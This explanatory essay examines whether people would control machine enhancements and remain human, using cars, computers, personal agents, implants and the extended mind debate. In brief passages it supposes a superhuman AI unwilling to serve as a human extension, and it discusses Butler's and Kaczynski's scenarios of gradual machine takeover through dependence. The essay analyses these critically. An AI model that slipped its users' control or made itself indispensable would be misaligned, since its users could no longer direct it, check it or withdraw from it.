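# Human enhancement by machines: whether people would control their own upgrades and remain human

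## What the question asks

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's abilities above their healthy level. The blogger and cartoonist Tim Urban described one form it might take in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (April 2017), a very long illustrated essay on Neuralink, a company Elon Musk had founded to link brains to computers. Urban thought Neuralink aimed to change what people would be in the future, whereas Musk's electric car and rocket companies aimed to change what people would do.

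Urban describes the history of technology as one of handing over work. Horses and then cars took over the work of the legs, and factory machines took over the work of the arms. Books stored people's memories long before computers did it better. Urban writes that people had never found a way to hand over the processing of information until the first digital computers of the 1940s, which is roughly right, though it leaves out the abacus and the adding machine. Throughout, the machines remained extensions of the people who used them. Urban remarks that it seems almost silly to say that the technology we make belongs to us, because it always has.

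Thinking was the remaining ability to extend. An extension that could think would be the most useful one ever built, but it would also differ in kind from a car. Urban asks whether something better at thinking than any human would be "fully content to serve as a human extension", even if its makers had built it for that purpose. He answers that nobody knows, and that it is safe to say such a machine might not be.

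In this passage, "belongs" could mean two things. A car belongs to its driver as property, while an arm belongs to a person as part of the body. A machine joined to the brain might belong in only one of these ways. Urban mostly uses "us" to mean humanity as a whole, but an upgrade could be under human control without being under its user's control, if the manufacturer's employees controlled it. "Content" suggests a machine with wishes of its own, but the worry doesn't depend on that, since a machine with no feelings could still fail to do what its user told it to do.

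### Enhancement, therapy and upgrades

An enhancement raises a person's abilities above what they had when healthy, while a therapy restores an ability they have lost. The philosopher Peter Singer (2017) used this distinction in writing about Neuralink. He said that existing devices did not take anyone past the abilities of a normal healthy person, whereas Musk hoped to add to people's intelligence and memory.

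The same procedure can be treatment in one case and enhancement in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Sometimes a single use is both. The same entry raises the question of whether engineers should make powered wheelchairs slow down and stop at the distance where a walker would get tired, to avoid enhancing their users, which presumably no one wants. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, call such mixed cases "therapeutic enhancements". Their examples include COVID-19 vaccines, since immunity to that virus is not part of the normal human condition, and arguably devices that let paralysed people operate a computer by thought, which healthy people cannot do.

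Some philosophers would drop the line between therapy and enhancement. A piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses a definition on which an enhancement is any change in someone's biology or psychology that improves their chances of a good life. All of medicine then counts as enhancement, and, as the piece objects, so do sports training and academic study. Dropping the line would matter little for questions about control, since anyone able to switch off an implant remotely can do it to a user who was born deaf or to one who bought an extra sense. It would matter more for whether people would remain human, because therapy brings people back to what humans already were, and the worry is about going beyond that.

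An upgrade here is any machine that enhances a person. This is broader than the usual sense in bioethics, where "enhancement" mostly covers changes to the body and brain and leaves out tools. Erler and Müller illustrate the reason with a calculator, which gives its user the right answer to a hard multiplication without making the user any better at mathematics. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) set out the opposing argument in *Human Enhancement Ethics*. Shoes enhance the feet and a notepad enhances the memory, and it is far from obvious why it should matter, cost and convenience aside, whether a phone number is stored in a pocket or in a brain. They also recognize that once the word covers shoes, tea and literacy, it no longer picks out anything for ethicists to argue about, and that people who object to the newer enhancements have to draw a line somewhere.

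Urban's question still requires the broad definition of enhancement, which includes tools, because it begins with the car. Excluding tools would mean assuming that we can learn nothing about the implant from the car, which is one of the things we need to find out.

Upgrades differ in where they sit:

- People hold a pocket calculator. A car fits here too, loosely, since the driver works it by hand and foot.
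- People wear a wristwatch, which keeps time better than any unaided person can. (They wear spectacles as well, but those are usually therapy.)
- Surgeons implant cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve. In normal use these are therapy. Urban points out that pitches beyond the range of the human ear could go straight into the same nerve, and an implant that carried them would be an upgrade.
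- A web search engine works over a network, on computers that its user never sees.

The groups overlap, since a phone is both held and networked. No familiar implant is purely an enhancement.

Brain-computer interfaces and AI models come up often in discussions of future upgrades. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Some BCIs use electrodes that surgeons place inside the head, while others pick up brain activity from outside, for instance through a headband. An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities mainly from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that programmers write. Models such as Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks that people give them in ordinary language.

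When Urban was writing, "smarter than a person" was hypothetical, and the essay's main example was AlphaGo, a Google program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AI models can now solve problems that defeated the best human specialists for generations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

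Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that that proof took months of repeated work under expert guidance, so a person was still directing the machine from outside. A machine's ability to think and its connection to the brain are separate properties, and an upgrade can have either one alone. An ordinary car has neither. Present brain implants are connected to their users' brains but do little thinking for them, while Claude does thinking for its users but isn't connected to their brains. Musk's plan, in which an AI system would come to feel like a layer of the user's own mind, would combine the two. He told Urban that people without disabilities might be using brain interfaces in eight to ten years, and a columnist replied flatly in MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* that this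 would not happen. Their disagreement was about connecting machines to the brain, and machines have become better at thinking without that connection.

### Two questions, four outcomes

The question has two parts. The first is whether people would control their upgrades, which includes whether an upgrade does what its user tells it to do and whether the user could stop using it. The second is what kind of being the person is once the change is complete, and whether that being is still human. These are separate questions, so a person could keep control and remain human, keep control but not remain human, remain human but lose control, or do neither.

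| | Still human | No longer human |
|---|---|---|
| In control | A ferry pilot wears a headset that shows her the rocks under the water. She compares it with the chart and hangs it up when her shift ends. | Over two centuries a botanist swaps her body and brain, piece by piece, for machinery. She tests every piece and can reverse any step. She now lives on the sea floor and finds her way by sonar. |
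| Not in control | A salesman has an implant that supplies him with names and prices. One night its maker alters it to favour certain products. He cannot tell, and he cannot have it out. Otherwise he lives as he always did. | A man hands one mental task after another to an AI system, until nothing in him works like a human body or mind and the system's owner sets his goals. |

The salesman and the botanist each keep either control or their humanity, but not both. People often leave out such cases by talking as if the choice were between staying in control and ceasing to be human, which covers only the ferry pilot and the man in the last box.

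The salesman's case is the more believable of the two. People are already subject to many things they do not control, such as illnesses, employers and their own habits, and no one thinks this makes them less human. If upgrades do go wrong, the usual result may well be that people lose control but remain human. Their lives would look much the same from outside while fewer and fewer of their decisions were their own, so anyone watching only for a loss of humanity would miss the change.

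The botanist's case is stranger, but it doesn't look contradictory. Controlling an upgrade means being able to decide where it leads, and someone might decide to change a great deal. Good control could even make that more likely, since they can try each step knowing they can undo it.

Whether people control their upgrades and whether they remain human are different questions, but they can overlap in extreme cases. On some views, what matters about being human is the capacity to govern oneself by reason. A person who lost control of enough of his own thinking would then lose his humanity too, and the salesman would be moving towards the last box. This is a fair objection to separating the questions when machines take over reasoning itself. It is much weaker when machines merely disobey, as with the driver and the brakes. Even the salesman can still weigh up reasons, although someone has tampered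 with the information he weighs.

How many people belong in the right-hand column also depends on what "human" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a biological sense, being a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, from a moral sense, being a member of the moral community, with rights that others must respect. It attributes many apparent disagreements about enhancement to writers who switch between the two senses. The botanist has probably left the species, or at least no longer has the body of one of its members. If she still reasons, keeps her promises and cares what happens to her, there seems to be no reason to exclude her from the moral community, and in that sense she belongs beside the ferry pilot.

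An enhanced person might stop being human, stop being the same person, or stop having equal moral standing, and these three losses are easy to confuse. People stop being human when they no longer belong to the human kind, in whichever sense of "human" is in dispute. They stop being the same person when they cease to exist and someone else lives on in their place. They stop having equal moral standing when their interests count for more or less than other people's.

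Any of these could happen without the others. The fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog stops being human but remains the same person. Intelligent visitors from another planet would never have been human, but many people would still treat them as equals.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan uses "standing" to mean counting morally in one's own right and "status" to mean how much one counts compared with others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia follows this usage. In these terms, an inequality between enhanced and unenhanced people would be one of status. Unenhanced people could also be the ones who count for less, since greatly enhanced people might claim wider rights to match their greater abilities.

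## What it takes to control a machine, tested on cars and computers

Cars and computers are the usual examples of machines that stay under their users' control. That control has several parts, and it is less secure than it looks, partly because these machines have changed and partly because people have arranged their lives around them.

### Five tests of control

An upgrade is under its user's control to the extent that it passes five tests:

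- Command: the upgrade does what its user tells it to do.
- Checking: the user can tell whether it did so.
- Withdrawal: the user can stop the upgrade and live without it at a bearable cost.
- Ownership: nobody else can alter, direct or switch off the upgrade without the user's consent.
- Endorsement: the user approves of the upgrade by values that the upgrade did not itself put there.

The list is this reference's own way of sorting the arguments about control. Most machines pass each test to some degree, and a machine can fail one while passing the others. A betting app does exactly what the gambler tells it, and he can see that it has. But if the app gave him his taste for gambling, his approval of it is only weak evidence that he is in control.

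The closest idea in philosophy to these tests is "guidance control", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998 to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. It requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons and that it be the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to its entry on compatibilism (the view that people can be morally responsible even if earlier causes fix everything they do), illustrates the first requirement with Matilda, who is enjoying herself at a dance. She wouldn't stop dancing for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000 or more. That pattern is sane, but if she would stop for exactly $1,000 and not for $1,001, she would not be responding to reasons in the right way. To make the process her own, Matilda must see that her choices affect the world and accept that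 other people may fairly judge her for them. She must also have come to these beliefs by proper means, not through brainwashing or trickery.

Command and checking do for a machine roughly what responsiveness to reasons does for a mind, because the machine would do something different if the user had reason to want something different. Endorsement is close to the requirement that the process be the person's own. Some philosophers call that requirement "ownership", but here the word refers to other people's power over the machine. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a manipulator could install the right beliefs in someone along with everything else. Endorsement has the same difficulty, since an upgrade that could change its user's values might also change her view of where they came from.

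Withdrawal and ownership have no counterpart in guidance control, because Fischer and Ravizza did not think people must have been able to do otherwise to be responsible for what they did. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car with dual controls. The instructor could take over at any moment but is happy with the learner's route. The learner guides the car, although she could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza seem right about responsibility, since the turn is still her doing. But someone deciding whether to accept an implant would still want to know whether anyone else could take control of it.

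Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven extended guidance control to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with weapons mainly in mind. They argue that for people to control a machine, its behaviour must track the relevant people's reasons, so that it would change if their reasons changed. It must also be possible to trace what the machine does back to at least one person who can answer for it. Having a human "in the loop" is not enough on their account, because someone whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on influences the machine but doesn't meaningfully control it.

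### Four machines scored

An ordinary car, with pedals, a steering wheel and no network connection, does well on most of the tests, as does a computer that runs programs from a disk. Their successors, the driverless taxi and the personal agent (an AI system that acts for its user online), do worse.

| | Ordinary car | Offline computer | Driverless taxi | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Yes | Yes, to the letter | Destination only | Yes, but it fills in the details |
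| Checking | Mostly | Answers more than workings | Arrival more than driving | Results more than choices |
| Withdrawal | Depends where the user lives | Depends on the user's work | Easy for those who can still drive | Easy at first |
| Ownership | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Endorsement | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Doubtful |

The car's good score for command is the least surprising, because the car turns when the driver turns the wheel, except on ice. It scores nearly as well for checking, because the driver can look through the windscreen, but she can check only what she can see. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. Owners didn't know this and couldn't have found out by driving attentively.

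A computer does what its program specifies, which is often not what the user meant. Its answers are also hard to check, since people mostly use computers for calculations they don't want to do themselves. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions slightly wrong, but only because he was doing unusually long calculations in number theory. Most owners would never have found out. Still, Intel could not remotely alter a Pentium that was already on someone's desk, so the offline computer passes the test of ownership.

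#### The driverless taxi

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, separates the reasons a driver may have into levels. Going home is a strategic reason, overtaking is a tactical one and steering is an operational one. (There are also moral reasons, such as respect for the rules of the road.) The driver of an ordinary car gives commands at all three levels, while a passenger in a driverless taxi gives only a strategic command, the destination.

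This isn't obviously a loss. Few passengers in taxis with human drivers have wanted to take the wheel. On the tracking view, the passenger needn't order each manoeuvre, as long as the car changes lanes the way the passenger would want. But the passenger can no longer insist on how the car drives. A passenger who thinks the car is too close to a cyclist can do little more than ask it to pull over.

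Partly automated cars may leave people worse off than taxis do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* warns that people in charge of intelligent systems can lose track of their role and become unable to steer the system effectively, while still being formally "in-the-loop" or legally liable. This could happen to a driver who has to take back the wheel after the car has been steering itself on the motorway.

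Ownership changes most. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) points out that control of an automated car may be spread over the government, regulators, the manufacturer and the driver. An automated taxi has no driver, so the passenger is a customer of the car and no longer its operator. A failure on ownership is not always a fault in the machine, because a pedestrian has good reason to want a regulator to be able to ground a dangerous fleet, whatever the passengers think.

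#### The personal agent

A personal agent works through the accounts that its user connects to it, so it can send his email and spend his money.

Suppose a man tells such an agent to buy his sister a birthday present for under £40 and write the card. It buys a teapot and writes four warm sentences. The agent has followed his instructions, but they left nearly everything open, so it chose the shop, the present and the tone of the card. He can quickly check the price, but to judge whether the teapot was a good choice he would have to look at other presents himself, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating. People with human assistants have the same problem. They usually deal with it by getting to know the assistant over time, which is harder with an agent because the company behind it can replace the underlying model overnight.

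Withdrawal is easy at first, since he can disconnect his accounts and write his own cards, as he did last year. Endorsement is harder to judge for the agent than for the other three machines. A car has some effect on what its driver wants, if only by making distant places seem near, but an agent chooses which options its user hears about and writes some of what he says to other people. After some years, the agent might have shaped much of his idea of a good present, or of how he talks to his sister, and he would be using that idea to judge the agent.

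### Doing without the machine

Ordinary cars and computers do worst on the test of withdrawal. A driver can stop the car whenever she likes, but she may not be able to live without it.

The English writer Samuel Butler took both sides of this question within about two years in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his New Zealand journalism. In a letter to the Christchurch *Press* in June 1863, signed "Cellarius", he argued that people were breeding their own successors. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that more people every day were spending their lives tending them. He expected people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought the machines would probably treat people well, since they would need people to repair them and build new ones. He still called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If anyone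 replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

The letter is partly a joke, but its last step is a serious argument that applies the withdrawal test to the whole human race. The argument proves too much, because if control required being able to live without tools, nobody would ever have been in control of anything. People could not give up farming either, or clothes in a cold country, yet it would be odd to say that farming and clothes control them. The Neuralink essay on Wait But Why makes a related point about knowledge: Einstein, raised in the woods and left to himself, would not have managed to invent the bow and arrow.

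In July 1865 the *Press* printed Butler's reply to his own earlier piece, whose author he called "a previous correspondent of this paper". He now argued that machines were extra limbs, which people had learned to add to their bodies by forethought, starting with a stick, and that it was a mistake to treat them as separate creatures. An umbrella, for example, is an organ for keeping dry, and a pocket-book holds a man's memory. On this view the problem of withdrawal disappears, since nobody thinks a man is his leg's servant just because he would hate to lose it.

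Butler's own best example causes difficulties for the theory, though. He called the railway train "that seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once", but none of the five hundred steers it. They can't make it stop at a village where it doesn't usually stop, and they lose it if the company closes the line. Passengers depend on the train as they do on their own limbs, but they can move their limbs at will, and nobody else can withdraw them.

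This suggests a way to reconcile the two articles. Dependence on a machine is fairly harmless while the user keeps command and ownership of it, as with a wooden leg or spectacles. It becomes serious when the user loses either one, because they then have a reason to give up the machine but can't. Butler returned to the subject in his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, in which a professor warns that machines turn from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. His countrymen side with him over another writer, who defends machines as limbs, and they smash the machines.

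#### Illich's arithmetic

In 1973 the social critic Ivan Illich tried to show that the ordinary car was already a case of this kind. He estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car. This included time spent driving, sitting in traffic and parking, as well as the hours he worked to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and tickets. The man travelled 7,500 miles a year, which works out at about 4.7 miles for each hour spent, the speed of a brisk walk.

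The sum is open to criticism because Illich did not break down the 1,600 hours. Driving 7,500 miles takes only 300 hours even at an average of 25 miles an hour, so a large part of the total was presumably working time. That depends on wages, since a driver who earns twice as much needs half as many hours to pay the same bills. Walking the same distance would take longer, between 1,875 and 2,500 hours at the three to four miles an hour that Illich allowed for people on foot.

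Illich answered that people on foot don't need to go so far. In countries without a transport industry, he said, people walked wherever they wanted to go and spent 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time on it, compared with 28 per cent in America. He blamed vehicles for much of the extra distance, which meant that cars were saving their owners time on journeys that cars had made necessary. Once most people drive, shops and hospitals move to where drivers can reach them, and motorways cut off the fields beyond.

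Illich called this a "radical monopoly". In an ordinary monopoly, one firm controls a market, as Ford would if it sold every car. A radical monopoly exists when an industrial product becomes the main way of meeting a need that people used to meet themselves. His clearest example is shoes. Many people in Latin America had always gone barefoot or worn sandals, until schools, employers and public offices in some countries began to turn away anyone without shoes. The shoe manufacturers had not planned this, and there was nothing wrong with the shoes.

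Some of the claims Illich built on this idea are hard to accept. He held that time grew scarce everywhere once some vehicle had passed 15 miles an hour, though he admitted that his information was limited. He also thought free public transport would leave people just as captive, but some people in cities with good trains give up their cars without much regret. Where a town keeps its pavements and buses, it stays easy to live without a car.

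Still, how hard it is to give up a machine depends on what everybody else has done about it, and this changes how the withdrawal test works. A woman can sell her car, but she can't bring back the grocer who used to be at the end of her road. The car may be as responsive as when she bought it twenty years earlier, and still entirely hers, but it has gone from a convenience to a necessity.

#### Keeping the car and losing the rest

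*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired*, reprinted a passage that takes this much further. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found some merit in it before he turned the page and saw that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but did not think this was a reason to dismiss the argument.

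Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make all the decisions or keep control over them. The first case could come about without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for people to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". This adds a mechanism to Butler's 1863 argument, and the mechanism is believable because each step is sensible.

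In the second, more original case, humans keep control of machines, but the ordinary man controls only "certain private machines of his own, such as his car or his personal computer", while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Since nobody needs his labour any more, he has nothing to bargain with, and his life depends on whether the elite is ruthless or kind. This would be true even if his car fully passed all five tests.

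Ordinary people have never controlled large systems singlehandedly. No one person controls the electricity grid, for example, but people have some influence over it through elections, courts and its need for workers and paying customers. Kaczynski himself says that an elite controls large systems today, so his argument depends on the claim that ordinary people will lose this influence when machines do the work. That might happen, but he assumes it rather than showing it, and elites often disagree among themselves.

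The exception he allowed is out of date. In 2000, private cars and personal computers were separate from the large systems, but driverless taxis and personal agents are the parts of those systems that customers see. Anyone who worries about the second case has more reason to worry now, because the private machines that were supposed to stay in ordinary people's hands are becoming part of the large systems.

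### Skills that fade

A machine can also become harder to give up because its user loses skill. Someone who lets a machine do a task for years may find, when she switches it off, that she can no longer do the task as well as she once could. Many people fear this, but surprisingly little research has tested it directly.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes a test of 50 young people in Montreal who drove at least four days a week. The drivers estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use, then explored virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned where each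 object lay among the landmarks could still find it, but one who had learned a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids" would go wrong.

Drivers who had used satellite navigation for more hours did somewhat worse on the first trial with the new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, so navigation use accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between drivers. Heavier users also drew poorer maps of the other maze and noticed fewer landmarks. These relationships are weak, and nine of the 33 correlations between navigation habits and maze performance in this part of the study were statistically significant.

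About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one maze trial. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.10 and −0.91.

The main doubt is whether relying on a navigation system makes people worse at finding their way, or people who are already bad at it have more reason to buy one. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower than light users did. But in the same study, drivers who gave themselves good ratings did slightly worse on the maze trials with new pairs. These ratings seem to be a poor guide to what the mazes measured, so they can't rule out that weaker navigators used the device more. *How is GPS used?* lists several other studies that link dependence on satellite navigation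 to poorer spatial abilities and to anxiety about getting lost, but these correlations don't settle the direction of cause either.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The gap remained after statistical adjustment for other differences.

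If the AI caused that drop, it is a large one for three months. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the review lists a trend already under way, a different mix of patients, and the season as other possible causes. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors who work with AI, and it treats the result as an early signal.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. Among doctors new to colonoscopy, those who had trained with AI detection did better in their later examinations than those who had trained in the usual way. The study included only six doctors, so one gifted doctor could account for much of the difference. The two results are still compatible, because beginners may learn where to look from the machine, while experts who start to rely on it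 may look less carefully.

#### The case for letting skills go

Many people would say that none of this matters. Hardly anyone now can start a fire with sticks, and people spend that time on better things. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline made a strong version of this argument about space travel in 1960, in the article that introduced the word "cyborg". They said that an astronaut who has to keep checking and adjusting equipment just to stay alive becomes a slave to the machine. They proposed more machinery, joined more closely to the body and working without the astronaut's attention, such as a small pump under the skin that released drugs at a steady rate. The astronaut would then be free to explore and think.

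For Clynes and Kline, then, giving up command over a machine could add to a person's control over her life. That is clearly right in some cases, since people don't command their heartbeats and would be worse off if they had to. But it also makes it harder to stop using the machine. An astronaut who depends on the pump can't switch it off millions of miles from a hospital. Clynes and Kline could answer that she already depends on her spacesuit in the same way.

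How far the argument applies depends on what the skill was for. People don't need to know how to light a fire with sticks to tell whether a cooker is working. But a doctor who gets worse at spotting adenomas becomes less able to notice when the AI has missed one, as well as less able to manage without it. The same is true of the man with the personal agent if he forgets how to choose a present. Skills like these seem worth keeping up even when the machine is better on average, and a hospital could do this cheaply by having its doctors work some days with the AI off.

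### Pressure to adopt

People who don't yet have a machine might also lack control over whether to get one. D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, told the audience at the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver that they would one day decide to have a chip in their brains. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he expects that someone at work will get the chip first. The others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in, because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with."

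As a forecast, this assumes that a brain implant would do much more for its owner than the same AI on a phone. But a worker whose agent writes her reports may gain little from giving it orders by thought. If so, the pressure Phoenix describes will fall on people who refuse to use agents, not on those who refuse implants. According to the article itself, there is good reason to doubt that any merger is imminent.

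Suppose he is right, though, and an accountant who never wanted a chip gets one because her colleagues have. She still seems to control that choice. Fischer and Ravizza count threats among the things that can take away guidance control, but nobody has threatened her. She has weighed her reasons and acted on them, much as Matilda would stop dancing for $1,000. It would also be strange to say that people control only the choices they make without pressure, since most decisions about work involve some.

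Whether she chose freely depends on what she would have lost by refusing, and on who set those consequences. If she would have lost only a little of her bonus, she chose freely enough. If she could never have worked as an accountant again, she is in the position of the barefoot villager outside the school, even if nobody planned it. An accountant who takes the chip to keep her job would also lose the job by having it removed, so a person who had little choice about adopting an upgrade will usually fail the withdrawal test from the first day. Removing the chip would also require surgery, whereas a colleague with a smartphone can leave it in a drawer at weekends.

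She may not even end up better off. If the chips only help accountants win clients from one another, then once everyone has one, no one has an advantage and all of them have taken on the risks of an operation. If the chips help them catch errors that would have ruined their clients, the pressure does some good and looks more like the pressure on a surgeon to learn a safer technique. Most real upgrades would probably do some of both.

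A rule can give people back the choice of whether to upgrade when the gain from upgrading is mainly an advantage over rivals. Sports bodies ban certain drugs partly for the sake of athletes who would rather not take them but would be at a disadvantage if they alone abstained. Governments could similarly forbid employers to require implants or ask about them. That would help with employers' demands, but it would do less for an accountant whose clients prefer a faster firm.

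## When a machine becomes part of the person who uses it

The five tests of control treat the upgrade as separate from its user. That works for a hammer or a car, but it is odd to say that people control their own memory. When someone asks a woman for her sister's birthday, the date comes to her and she says it, without ordering her memory to fetch it and then checking that it has done so.

If a machine came to work as part of a person's mind, the tests of whether she controls it would change. The test of command would hardly apply, since people don't give instructions to the parts of themselves they think with. Giving up the machine would be an injury rather than an inconvenience, because she would lose part of her mind. Ownership would matter more, because a company that altered her memory without asking would be interfering with her, and not just with her property, as when it alters the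 software in her car.

So it matters whether a machine can be part of someone's mind. Butler's remark about the pocket-book was at least half a joke. The serious version of his idea is called the extended mind, the view that things outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for this view is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not only to put it in place.

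Suppose a future player has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. Most people would call that thinking, but the button does the same job. The fact that only the implant is inside the skull doesn't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether the mind stops at the skull. Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from this, which Clark later named the parity principle: if something in the world does a job that we would count as part of thinking if it were done in the head, it is part of thinking.

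They then extend the rule from thinking to belief:

1. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
2. What made this a belief was the part it played in her life. It was available when she needed it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walked.
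3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The entry plays the part for him that memory plays for Inga.
4. By the parity principle, the entry's being outside his head is not in itself a reason to treat it differently.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

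The usual reply is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum after reading it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody describes Inga the same way, as believing only that her memory held the address. This answer works as long as Otto uses the notebook without thinking about it. But when he has to search his coat pockets for it, he does seem to have beliefs about the notebook.

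The argument depends mostly on step 2. Someone who thinks a belief must be a state of a brain will reject that step, and Clark and Chalmers don't claim that their use of "belief" matches ordinary English. They recommend using the word more widely because they think the wider use explains more of what people do.

They also don't think that everything a person can look up is part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets certain conditions:

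- Constant use: he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic trust: he accepts what he reads there as soon as he reads it.

Clark and Chalmers suggest a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier and that it is in the notebook because he did. They are unsure about this condition, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing.

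### A car, a phone, an assistant and an implant

An ordinary car does poorly on these conditions. Many drivers use one constantly, but apart from the fuel gauge and a few other dials, it holds little information for them to act on. A driver may come to feel the width of her car almost as she feels the width of her shoulders. Perhaps that makes the car an extension of her body in a loose sense, but it doesn't make the car part of her mind.

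Under this theory, some of a phone's functions count as part of its user's mind and others don't. If a woman never learned her husband's number but taps his name several times a day without wondering whether the phone has it right, her contact list meets the theory's criteria about as well as Otto's notebook does. The phone's calculator may also count, as part of how she works things out. (The philosopher Brie Gertler illustrates the theory with a calculator that its owner keeps clipped to her at all times.) Clark excluded Google searches made from a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find. If he is right, a search engine could become part of a user's mind because she grew more trusting, with no change to the machine, which is a strange result.

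AI assistants are harder to classify. They are easy to reach, and some people consult them all day, but much of what an assistant writes is new to its user, whereas Otto's notebook contained only what he had put in it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category for this, somewhere between creating something under one's own direction and drawing on a process outside the body. If a man types half a sentence and accepts the ending his assistant offers, he neither had that ending in mind nor looked it up, but he may start to mean it as he reads it.

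According to Clark, the implant in the Tetris example counts as part of the person, but not because it is inside the skull. If a woman had to check each of her implant's readings against a printed chart before using them, the implant would be a tool rather than part of her, even though it was in her head.

The implant of the salesman described earlier meets all three of the 1998 conditions. He uses it constantly, it responds at once, and he believes what it gives him, even after its maker has altered it. By that standard the implant is part of his mind, partly because he doesn't check it. A machine can therefore become part of a person partly through a habit that also makes it fail a test of control.

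### Being connected and being part

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that one thing can be closely connected to another without being part of it. The nerves leading into a muscle, for example, act on it reliably but aren't part of it. On their view, a notebook is part of a mind only if what goes on in the notebook is the kind of process that minds consist of, and they think it isn't. Ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on their meaning, while a thought about a tree needs no such agreement.

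In his reply, printed after the chapter by Adams and Aizawa, Clark argues that a single brain cell doesn't think either, and nobody concludes from this that it can't be part of a mind. He had already answered the objection about ink by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. The meaning of those words would depend on agreement, just like the meaning of the words in Otto's notebook, and we would surely call them memories.

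The Martian example seems to answer the objection about ink, but the objection about connection is harder to answer. Clark agrees that only some connections make a thing part of a mind, so his argument depends on the conditions a connection must meet, and he describes those as rough and ready.

Part of the case against treating tools as part of the mind has weakened. Adams and Aizawa argued that household electronics process information differently from brains, and that this is why brains can handle language and recognise faces in varying conditions while personal computers and mobile phones can't. Phones can now do both, so although they may well work differently from brains, the gap in ability no longer helps to show this. Adams and Aizawa also limited their claim to people and tools as they are, and didn't rule out that a mind could extend beyond the brain. They might accept a future implant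 as part of the mind if it worked enough like living nerve tissue.

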